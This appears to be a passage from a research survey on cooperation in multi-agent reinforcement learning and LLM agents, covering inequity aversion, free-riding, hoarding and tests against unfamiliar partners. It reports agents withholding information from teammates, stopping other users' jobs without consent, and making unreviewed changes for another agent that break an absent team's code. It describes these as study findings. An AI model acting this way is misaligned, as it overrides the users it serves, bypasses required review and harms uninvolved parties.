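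The researchers also varied the two settings separately. More altruism led to more cleaning. A stronger concern for fairness hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but led the agents to divide the work and the apples more equally. Extreme altruism sharply reduced equality.

In Harvest, the combined preference also did best, with a total of 720 per game, compared with 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse agents. These figures come from a single training run per method. With five agents, changing how much they cared about fairness made almost no difference until the concern became extreme, and even then it didn't fully prevent overpicking. Agents can strip an orchard bare while sharing the harvest equally, so a dislike of inequality alone gives them little reason to stop.

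### Estimating what others earn

All of these preferences require agents to know one another's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues' self-referenced preferences use the estimates mentioned earlier instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards. Agents don't need to share their rewards, but during training each agent still receives every other agent's observations and actions.

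An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low running total of rewards, even though apples will soon grow for it. Agents with a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating apples in response to this apparent inequality. The researchers therefore also added a look-ahead, which estimates what another agent can expect to earn from its current position.

The table shows results for five agents in Clean Up, averaged over eight training runs.

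| Preference | Others' rewards | Total return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 5 |
| Prosocial | True | 1,530 | 0 |
| Prosocial | Estimated | 1,286 | 83 |
| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | Estimated | 1,353 | 252 |

In the version of the estimated prosocial preference shown here, the estimates change how strongly training reinforces each action, rather than the reward itself.

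Agents with estimated inequity aversion produced a total about 12% lower than the prosocial agents with true rewards, but divided it almost equally. The poorest agent got 252, compared with an equal share of 271. The agents also shared the cleaning. The two poorest did about half of it, slightly more than the 40% they would have done under an equal division.

The agents that estimated each other's rewards also had the look-ahead, which the agents with true rewards lacked, so this comparison alone doesn't show that agents do better when they can't see each other's rewards. With five agents, adding the look-ahead to the estimates roughly doubled total production. With seven, it made no clear difference, and inequity-averse agents using estimates still produced about three times as much as those using true rewards. The advantage may therefore have different causes in groups of different sizes.

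When the researchers tuned the inequity weights for three and seven agents in Clean Up, they also ended up with little or no envy. For seven agents using estimates, the envy weight α was 0.003 and the guilt weight β was 0.1. This agrees with Hughes and colleagues' finding that guilt, rather than envy, helps in this game.

In Commons Harvest, inequity aversion lowered the total return from 211 for seven selfish agents to −1,935 for seven inequity-averse agents with true rewards, because the inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. Hughes and colleagues had found that one envious agent could protect an orchard, but a whole group of envious agents may end up in a cycle of fines.

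Prosocial agents with true rewards earned a total of 657 in Commons Harvest, but one of them collected about 560 of that. With estimated rewards, prosocial agents earned 416. The poorest agent in both groups had an average return below 10, compared with 28 among selfish agents, so a higher total didn't mean that everyone was better off.

Agents with estimated inequity aversion stopped cooperating when they could see only a 15-by-15 area around themselves. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead was wrong about positions on parts of the map the agent had not seen. Removing the look-ahead restored some cooperation. Estimated prosocial preferences still worked with limited vision.

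### A ledger for taking turns

Even agents that dislike inequality can leave the same members of a group with an unpleasant job every time. Mohamed and colleagues studied this in a five-agent version of the Escape Room game described earlier, where at least three agents have to pull the lever before the others can leave. Inequity-averse agents learned to reach the highest possible total reward, 17, but the same three agents lost 1 in every episode while the same two earned 10.

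A single episode can't be fair, because an agent always has to pull the lever. Each agent therefore kept a running average of its estimates of every agent's reward in past episodes. If an agent had received more than the others, the algorithm reduced the value of its further rewards.

With the ledger, the inequity-averse agents took on both roles, and the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode. But the group's total return fell to 13.08. The ledger records who has pulled the lever before but doesn't assign who should pull it next, so too many or too few agents often pulled it. On average, each agent pulled it on the first step about 35% of the time. Independent choices at that rate produce exactly three pullers only 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Agents that followed a fixed rota could have reached the full 17, or 3.4 each.

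When the researchers applied the ledger from the beginning of training, it penalised the first agent to earn any reward, and cooperation never developed. They therefore left it off until at least one agent averaged a reward of more than 2 per episode.

### Do language models show inequity aversion?

Researchers measure envy and guilt in a language model, rather than adding terms for them, by having it play economic games and finding the parameters that best fit its choices. They often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that most people offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and that responders often reject low offers.

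Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small and now old Google model, play both roles with sums from 2 to 10. They estimated its envy from the lowest offer it usually accepted and its guilt from its average offer.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 |
| Typical human estimates, as given in the paper | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

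Gemma's guilt is higher than its envy, the reverse of the usual human pattern. The direction is plausible, since Gemma made generous offers and accepted almost anything, but the numbers are less reliable. A responder with envy of α = 0.454 should reject any offer below 24%, such as 1 or 2 out of 10, yet Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 while the other player gets 9 requires that 1 − 8α is at least 0, so Gemma's envy can be at most 1/8.

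The estimate of guilt (β) has a similar problem. In this model, a proposer that isn't worried about rejection offers half whenever β is above 0.5, so an offer close to half doesn't show whether β is 0.55 or 0.95. A proposer that expects the other player to reject low offers may offer close to half even if it is selfish.

Dictator games avoid this last problem because the recipient has no say in how much the other player gives. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. In the ultimatum game, every model tested except DeepSeek accepted lower offers than people did. These results also look like more guilt and less envy than people show. But a model that had learned to answer "half" when asked how to split a sum would behave similarly. The models also differed considerably from one another.

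### What a fitted parameter can show

According to the inequality for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with Gemma's fitted values should cooperate if it is more than 71% sure that the other player will. For a player with α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, which are within the human range above, the threshold is 95%. Gemma should therefore cooperate more readily than people, if its parameters carry over from bargaining to social dilemmas.

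Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences carry over in this way. They measured language models' preferences with 15 standard tests and had the models play three social dilemmas: a public-goods game, a shared-resource game, and a game in which a group has to avert a collective risk. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but parameters fitted to play in one dilemma had some predictive value in the others.

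One reason for the difference may be that the same choice can have several causes. Abels and colleagues point out that a model may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, expects something in return, or misjudges what the other player will do. A model that plans only one step ahead can look selfish when it has just overlooked the consequences. Their method therefore estimates preferences along with features such as short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices. Leaving these out may cause their effects to be misattributed to envy, guilt or altruism.

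Parameters can also change during a game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them, and each paid its bid. If each agent considers only the current round, both bid 0.5 and net 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares but net 0.9 each.

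A formula fitted to the agents' behavior gives one weight, θ, to the other agents' payoffs and a second weight to keeping an agent's own action close to theirs. When the agents could see each other's actions, θ grew as they responded to each other. It shrank as the final round approached, and it fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent went above the cooperative amount. This pattern fits an agent that cooperates because it expects to benefit later, since an agent that valued its opponent's payoff for its own sake would have no reason to stop in the last round.

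The wording of the prompt mattered too. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round played selfishly. In the cooperative version, the prompt explained that both agents would profit from lower bids and told them to match low bids and punish high ones, so a high θ in that version partly measures how well the model followed instructions.

Abels and colleagues used this sensitivity as a test by giving the models 24 personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment or for their own payoff. The preferences they inferred from the models' play broadly matched these instructions, though more closely for some models and games than for others. An envy or guilt parameter fitted to a language model therefore describes the model together with its prompt, and may change if the prompt changes.

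## When do language-model agents defect or hoard?

When contributing requires a sacrifice, some language models free-ride, while others keep contributing even when it can't help anyone. No single trait, such as the ability to reason, explains the difference. Groups also achieve much less than they could when helping requires no sacrifice or when each agent works for a different user, but most of that shortfall looks like poor coordination rather than greed.

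### When helping is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game in which agents had no reason to withhold help. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could request pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks without limit or cost, and a public directory listed who held what. A finished task earned its owner $10,000 in the game, but the prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

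An agent neither gains nor loses by sending a piece, so this is not a social dilemma. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. The table shows each model's output as a percentage of that total, first when the agents did everything themselves, then when software sent all requests for them, and finally when software answered all requests.

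| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Newer models have since replaced all eight. Output had almost no relation to the models' scores on a general ranking of ability.

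OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did well when software answered requests and badly when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information. The evidence is strongest for o3, which answered only 60% of requests. It wrote about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first in 39% of its private notes. It also called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

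The explanation doesn't fit o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests without automation. If unwillingness to share had been its main problem, having software send the requests should not have cut its output by two-thirds. Its reply rate did fall to 77%, but it also submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95%, which hoarding would not explain. Only 0.1% of its analysed private notes mentioned withholding, even though it completed an average of just 27 tasks in those runs. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, since messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3.

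The reply rate is also an imperfect measure of willingness to help. An appendix table gives o3-mini's rate without automation as 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs. Once several agents hold the same piece, the requester needs only one of them to reply. With more explicit instructions, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 57% of requests but completed 166 tasks.

The researchers tried three remedies: spelling out the best procedure, paying $1,000 for each piece shared, and hiding what other agents had earned. The payment raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while the procedure raised it to 63. The procedure helped GPT-5-mini and o3-mini more than the payment did, which suggests that unwillingness to share was not their main problem. Even for o3, the payment raised the reply rate only from 60% to 69%, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Hiding earnings roughly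 doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

Training can also encourage sharing. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), each agent sees part of a table of ratings and earns a reward for sending or requesting entries that help its teammates find the answer. The trained agents shared more of their private information and made better use of what teammates told them. The method resembles CREDIT, described earlier, but changes the model's weights instead of its prompt.

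### Do reasoning models free-ride?

When an agent must give something up to help, its share of the result can affect its choice, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Malenfant's game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models that reason at length before answering are more likely to free-ride. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

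Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. The prompt didn't tell agents what to aim for. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

The table counts an agent as free-riding in a round if it contributed five tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models.

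| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
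| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Punishment still reduced the agents' earnings. At high effort, o3-mini's contributions should have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens per round, but the agents ended up with 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

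The conventional models clearly contributed more, but reasoning may not explain the difference. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than reasoning time. o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort, although it also free-rode more at the highest setting. The researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each. All of these models are now several generations old.

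Later evidence also points away from reasoning as the main cause of defection. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "thinking" version 26.5%, a much smaller difference than we would expect if reasoning caused defection.

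Cooperation also changed between model generations. It rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, but fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Newer versions have replaced GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so these rates may not describe current models.

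Defection in the last of the ten rounds can't be punished, so that round helps show why a model cooperates. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Yao and colleagues similarly found that agents running on Gemini Pro cooperated less as the end approached.

Reasoning may instead make models respond more strongly to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the partner's strategy had a larger effect on the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 than on non-reasoning models. In a game where cooperating was also best for the individual player, all three reasoning models always cooperated, while the non-reasoning models sometimes didn't.

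### What training and memory change

A model's later training can also affect cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open model families, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

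Across six games, showing models the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 after further training. In one game, where an agent could pay to benefit two others, base models cooperated about 54% of the time with 40 visible rounds, and the fully trained versions about 10%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that training made the models less generous. The base models cooperated about equally often whether the benefit to others was 1.1 or 2.4 times the cost. A player choosing at random would cooperate half the time, so some of the base models' cooperation in this game may have reflected indifference to the payoffs.

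Longer histories reduce cooperation in some models but not others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), where models answered without writing out their reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round but 25% when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated 100% of the time in both cases.

### Paying whatever the risk

A high contribution rate can also hide that a model isn't responding to incentives at all. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool missed its target of 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

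If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, it keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. The group should therefore contribute only if the risk is above 50%, and at zero risk any contribution is wasted.

The table shows each agent's average contribution in groups of identical models. The last three columns use a more neutral prompt, which told agents that only their own final cash mattered.

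| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own cash | 10% risk, own cash | 90% risk, own cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models paid even though there was nothing to protect. Neutral wording alone made little difference, but stating a selfish goal stopped most of these payments. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly identified the strategy that earned more, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. Two of these models now have successors, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

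Selfishness does not explain every failure to contribute either. With the original prompt, Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. At a 90% risk, skipping the last contribution saves 2 units but endangers about 20, which is irrational even for a selfish player. One such agent could also cause a group that left no margin to miss the target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

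Ordinary free-riding appeared when partners were generous. When grouped with five Grok 4.20 agents, which overpaid, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units and paid less from the beginning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also paid less than an equal share, but mainly because they stopped once the pool was full. The study had only ten games per condition. Agents also had to add up the pool themselves, so some wasted payments may have been arithmetic errors.

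The mix of behaviours could change if users copy whichever agents earn most. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies under selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and instructions of more successful peers. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little.

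Huynh and colleagues ran simulations based on their own games and found that the outcome depended on population size. With only six agents, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. With 30, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50% or 90%.

### When each agent serves a different user

Agents may also have competing loyalties. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single agent that served everyone. They used four settings:

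- Researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share the machines that test their changes before a software release.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends or travellers make a joint order or booking, and one of them has a special request.

The table shows results for the two Claude models in the first three settings. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

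| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent met the special request about twice as often as teams did. Teams could exchange messages in these comparisons. Some settings also included GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-Max. Newer Claude and GPT models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

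The computing budget gave agents the clearest opportunity to hoard, but many did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. Unlike the lazy agents described earlier, the idle agents had not learned to do nothing by training on a team reward.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a good result for the group could come at the expense of a user who had not agreed to it.

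In the software release, teams rarely put the most valuable changes first. Both Claude models reached 97%, better than the single agent, when teams had the release manager's priority order and a leader who dropped the least important change. Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order alone, so its agents were evidently willing to give way but hadn't known which of them should.

At the clinic, the agents were often too reluctant to take a slot from another patient. An urgent patient could be seen in time only if a routine appointment moved, but Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer a waiting list, advice or the emergency department. With firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers, the teams' success rates rose to 95% and 92%, again above the single agent's.

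In the joint orders, messages often arrived too late. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams met the request 73% of the time when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 46% of the time without the block. Sonnet 5 teams met it 62% of the time with the block and 30% without it.

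Agents also made changes that went against the special request in at least 65% of team runs with each of the Claude and GPT models. Agents in the Claude teams made unsupported claims about a person in more than half of their runs. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human judgments.

The comparison with a single agent doesn't isolate the effect of competing loyalties, because the single agent also receives every user's request directly. A team of separate agents with the same information and a common goal would have helped show how much each difference mattered. The success of simple instructions suggests that conflicting interests account for only part of the gap.

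### When everyone chooses the same server

Groups can also waste a resource by leaving it unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent a job to run on one of two servers. In their main test, nine jobs remained and agents had one last chance to submit them. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two, and every agent had just learned that A was working again after a failure.

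GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A, so six jobs finished and B stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many jobs to B and finished 4.9 on average. If each agent had chosen A independently with 74% probability, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

The agents received identical prompts and couldn't see what the others were choosing, so they tended to respond in the same way, creating the same crowding problem as in the El Farol bar experiment described earlier. Greed can't explain these results. If the other eight agents all choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there but is certain to finish it at B, so a selfish agent that foresaw the others' choices would switch to B.

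Giving each of the nine agents a different random number, with no instructions for using it, helped two models. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs, up from 5.1 when all the agents received the same number, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also finished 7.25, up from 5.5. The total share of requests sent to A hardly changed, but the requests were better spread within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every request to A.

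### Favours that harm absent parties

Agents can also cause harm by being too willing to help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) placed two copies of a model in a shared code repository with separate tasks and no common reward. Each could edit only its own files and was instructed to request any other change through a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, one agent could finish its task only if the other made a change for it without review.

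The helper often agreed, even though it gained nothing. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, but the agents didn't know this. A safe alternative always existed. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the experiment.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours when harm was possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42–60% | 52–70% |
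| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43% | 43–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0–1% |

Several remedies were tested with GPT-6 Luna. In a run where favours occurred in 86% of tasks, telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer lowered the rate to 61%. Favours continued because helpers still volunteered when they saw a request. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours, but agents that needed help could not finish. Showing agents which earlier changes had broken something cut the harmful share of favours from 44% to 21%, while favours remained common.

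Help also became less common when it competed with the helper's own work. GPT-6 Luna did favours in 86% of tasks when it had 15 turns per task, 43% when it had eight, and none when it had four. When the researchers told it to help if possible, it did so in 87% of four-turn tasks, so it had been able to help within that limit.

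## Do learned sharing norms carry over to new partners and situations?

Agents that cooperate with their training partners often fail to cooperate with strangers, or let strangers exploit them. Cooperation has carried over best when agents trained with varied partners whose interests they couldn't be sure of. But researchers have mostly tested these agents in games they had already trained on.

At least four things can change after training:

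| What changes | Example in Cleanup |
|---|---|
| The partners | An agent joins a group it didn't train with |
| The mix of cooperators and defectors | Two of the seven agents stop cleaning |
| The payoffs | Apples become worth twice as much to some agents |
| The task | The agents move from Cleanup to Harvest |

An agent that copes with one of these changes may not cope with another. For example, it might work well with any group that keeps the river clean but still strip an orchard bare in Harvest.

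### Why cooperation can fail with strangers

Agents learn to handle only the behaviour they meet in training. Suppose agents train on a team reward in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this reference. They could learn to cooperate in every round, or they could learn tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Whichever of these strategies two players use, they cooperate throughout and earn 30 each, so training doesn't favour tit-for-tat. But against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 9 and unconditional cooperation earns 0. The guilty agents described earlier were easy to exploit for a similar reason.

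A division of labour can also break down when the group changes. Suppose one of seven agents in Cleanup has learned to clean and the other six to eat apples. If a researcher forms a new group of seven by drawing from these agents at random, with repeats allowed, there is a 34% chance that it contains no cleaner. No apples will then grow, even though every agent is behaving as it did in training.

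Agents that are willing to work can still get in each other's way if they have learned different conventions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and not at all if the agents clean both equally. Two groups that had learned to clean different kinds would therefore undo each other's work.

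### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard test of cooperation with strangers. Researchers first train a focal population of agents in one of the Melting Pot games for as long as they like. They then mix these agents with a background population that the agents have never met. Each pairing of a game with a background population is called a scenario. The focal agents can't learn during the test, and the score is their average reward, not counting the background agents.

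In some scenarios, the focal agents outnumber the strangers, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In others, the strangers are the majority, and the focal agents have to fit in. One scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) uses Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which berries ripen faster if most of the plants are the same colour. Four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve strangers that plant green ones. The four are too few to change the convention, so they have to go along with it.

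The researchers create the strangers by training agents to perform particular behaviours and combining these with simple scripts. One stranger in Cleanup, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each with individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, with a team reward. Overall, the agents trained on a team reward did worse with strangers. In Stag Hunt, two of the algorithms did about as well with either reward during training, but with strangers the team-reward agents' scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. The researchers explain that these agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. But in Cleanup, only agents trained on a team reward did significantly better than random.

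*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Team-reward agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in versions of Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harvest, as well as in Cleanup. The researchers had changed both the training setup and the scenarios, so which kind of reward works better seems to depend on these as well as on the game.

Agents can score well without cooperating. In one scenario of a cooking game, an agent acting at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents scored well by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

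### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which entrants submitted agents for four games: Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and a game about claiming territory. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios with background agents they couldn't inspect, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

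The winning entry used no learning. Its designers wrote separate rules for each game that let their agents distinguish one another from strangers, avoid attacks and plan routes. The designers could see where these rules failed and correct them by hand, which was easier because the games were simple.

Since the ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards, a team could do well by harming the background agents. Many high-ranking teams left the background agents with low rewards. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory between them. An organisation choosing agents to work alongside people would be unlikely to want this kind of cooperation.

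The two highest-ranking teams also placed where they did because of a few games, and did badly in others. The scenarios were not entirely new to the teams, which could adjust their agents during a ten-day practice phase after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more closely than they had intended.

### Did the highest scorers cooperate?

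Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate the entrants' cooperative abilities from other reasons for their scores. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven labels that went with lower scores, on the assumption that a real requirement makes a scenario harder. They then modelled an entry's expected score in a scenario as

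λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_7

where λ_j is the entry's estimated ability j if the scenario requires that ability, and otherwise a "base chance" ρ that is the same for every ability. An entry gets a high ρ if it does well when scenarios make few of these demands.

Higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances. They were also stronger in some cooperative abilities, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, following conventions or behaving well towards newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams probably gained much of their advantage in situations that didn't require cooperation.

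This is plausible, but anything that raises scores generally, such as finding the way around a map, will raise the base chance, ρ. The model also doesn't account for which game the agents were playing, so an entry could get a high base chance because it was very good at one game. Tešić and colleagues describe ρ as the chance of success without any cooperative demands, but their formula gives an expected score of ρ⁷ in such a scenario, which is 0.70 for a base chance of 0.95 and 0.48 for one of 0.90. The strangers' low rewards are more direct evidence that high scores didn't always come from cooperation.

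### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

A later contest tested whether language-model agents could cooperate in unfamiliar situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results of the contest, which took place in 2024. The agents act by describing in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "game master" decides what happens. There were five settings:

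- Reality-show contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.
- Friends choose a pub, although they have different favourites and some pubs may be closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them join, everyone's wages rise, but anyone who keeps working still gets paid.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their leaders have to win over their own villagers.

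The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could change only the code around it, such as its prompts and memory. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios, which varied the partners, time, place and number of players within the same five settings.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were an estimated 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The strike requires two of these, since an agent has to persuade others to join and then deter them from going back to work.

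The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring entries were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These effects are hard to separate because, by the paper's list, every setting except haggling requires persuasion, and both settings that require discouraging antisocial behaviour also require persuasion and calculation. The low scores could therefore partly reflect other difficulties in those settings.

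The choice of partners also affected the rankings. The leading entries then played one another in a second stage. By the contest's main rating, the first-stage leader came last of six, below the baseline, and the entry that had come fourth won. Three other ranking methods placed the first-stage leader fourth, so its exact position is uncertain, but all three also placed the new winner first.

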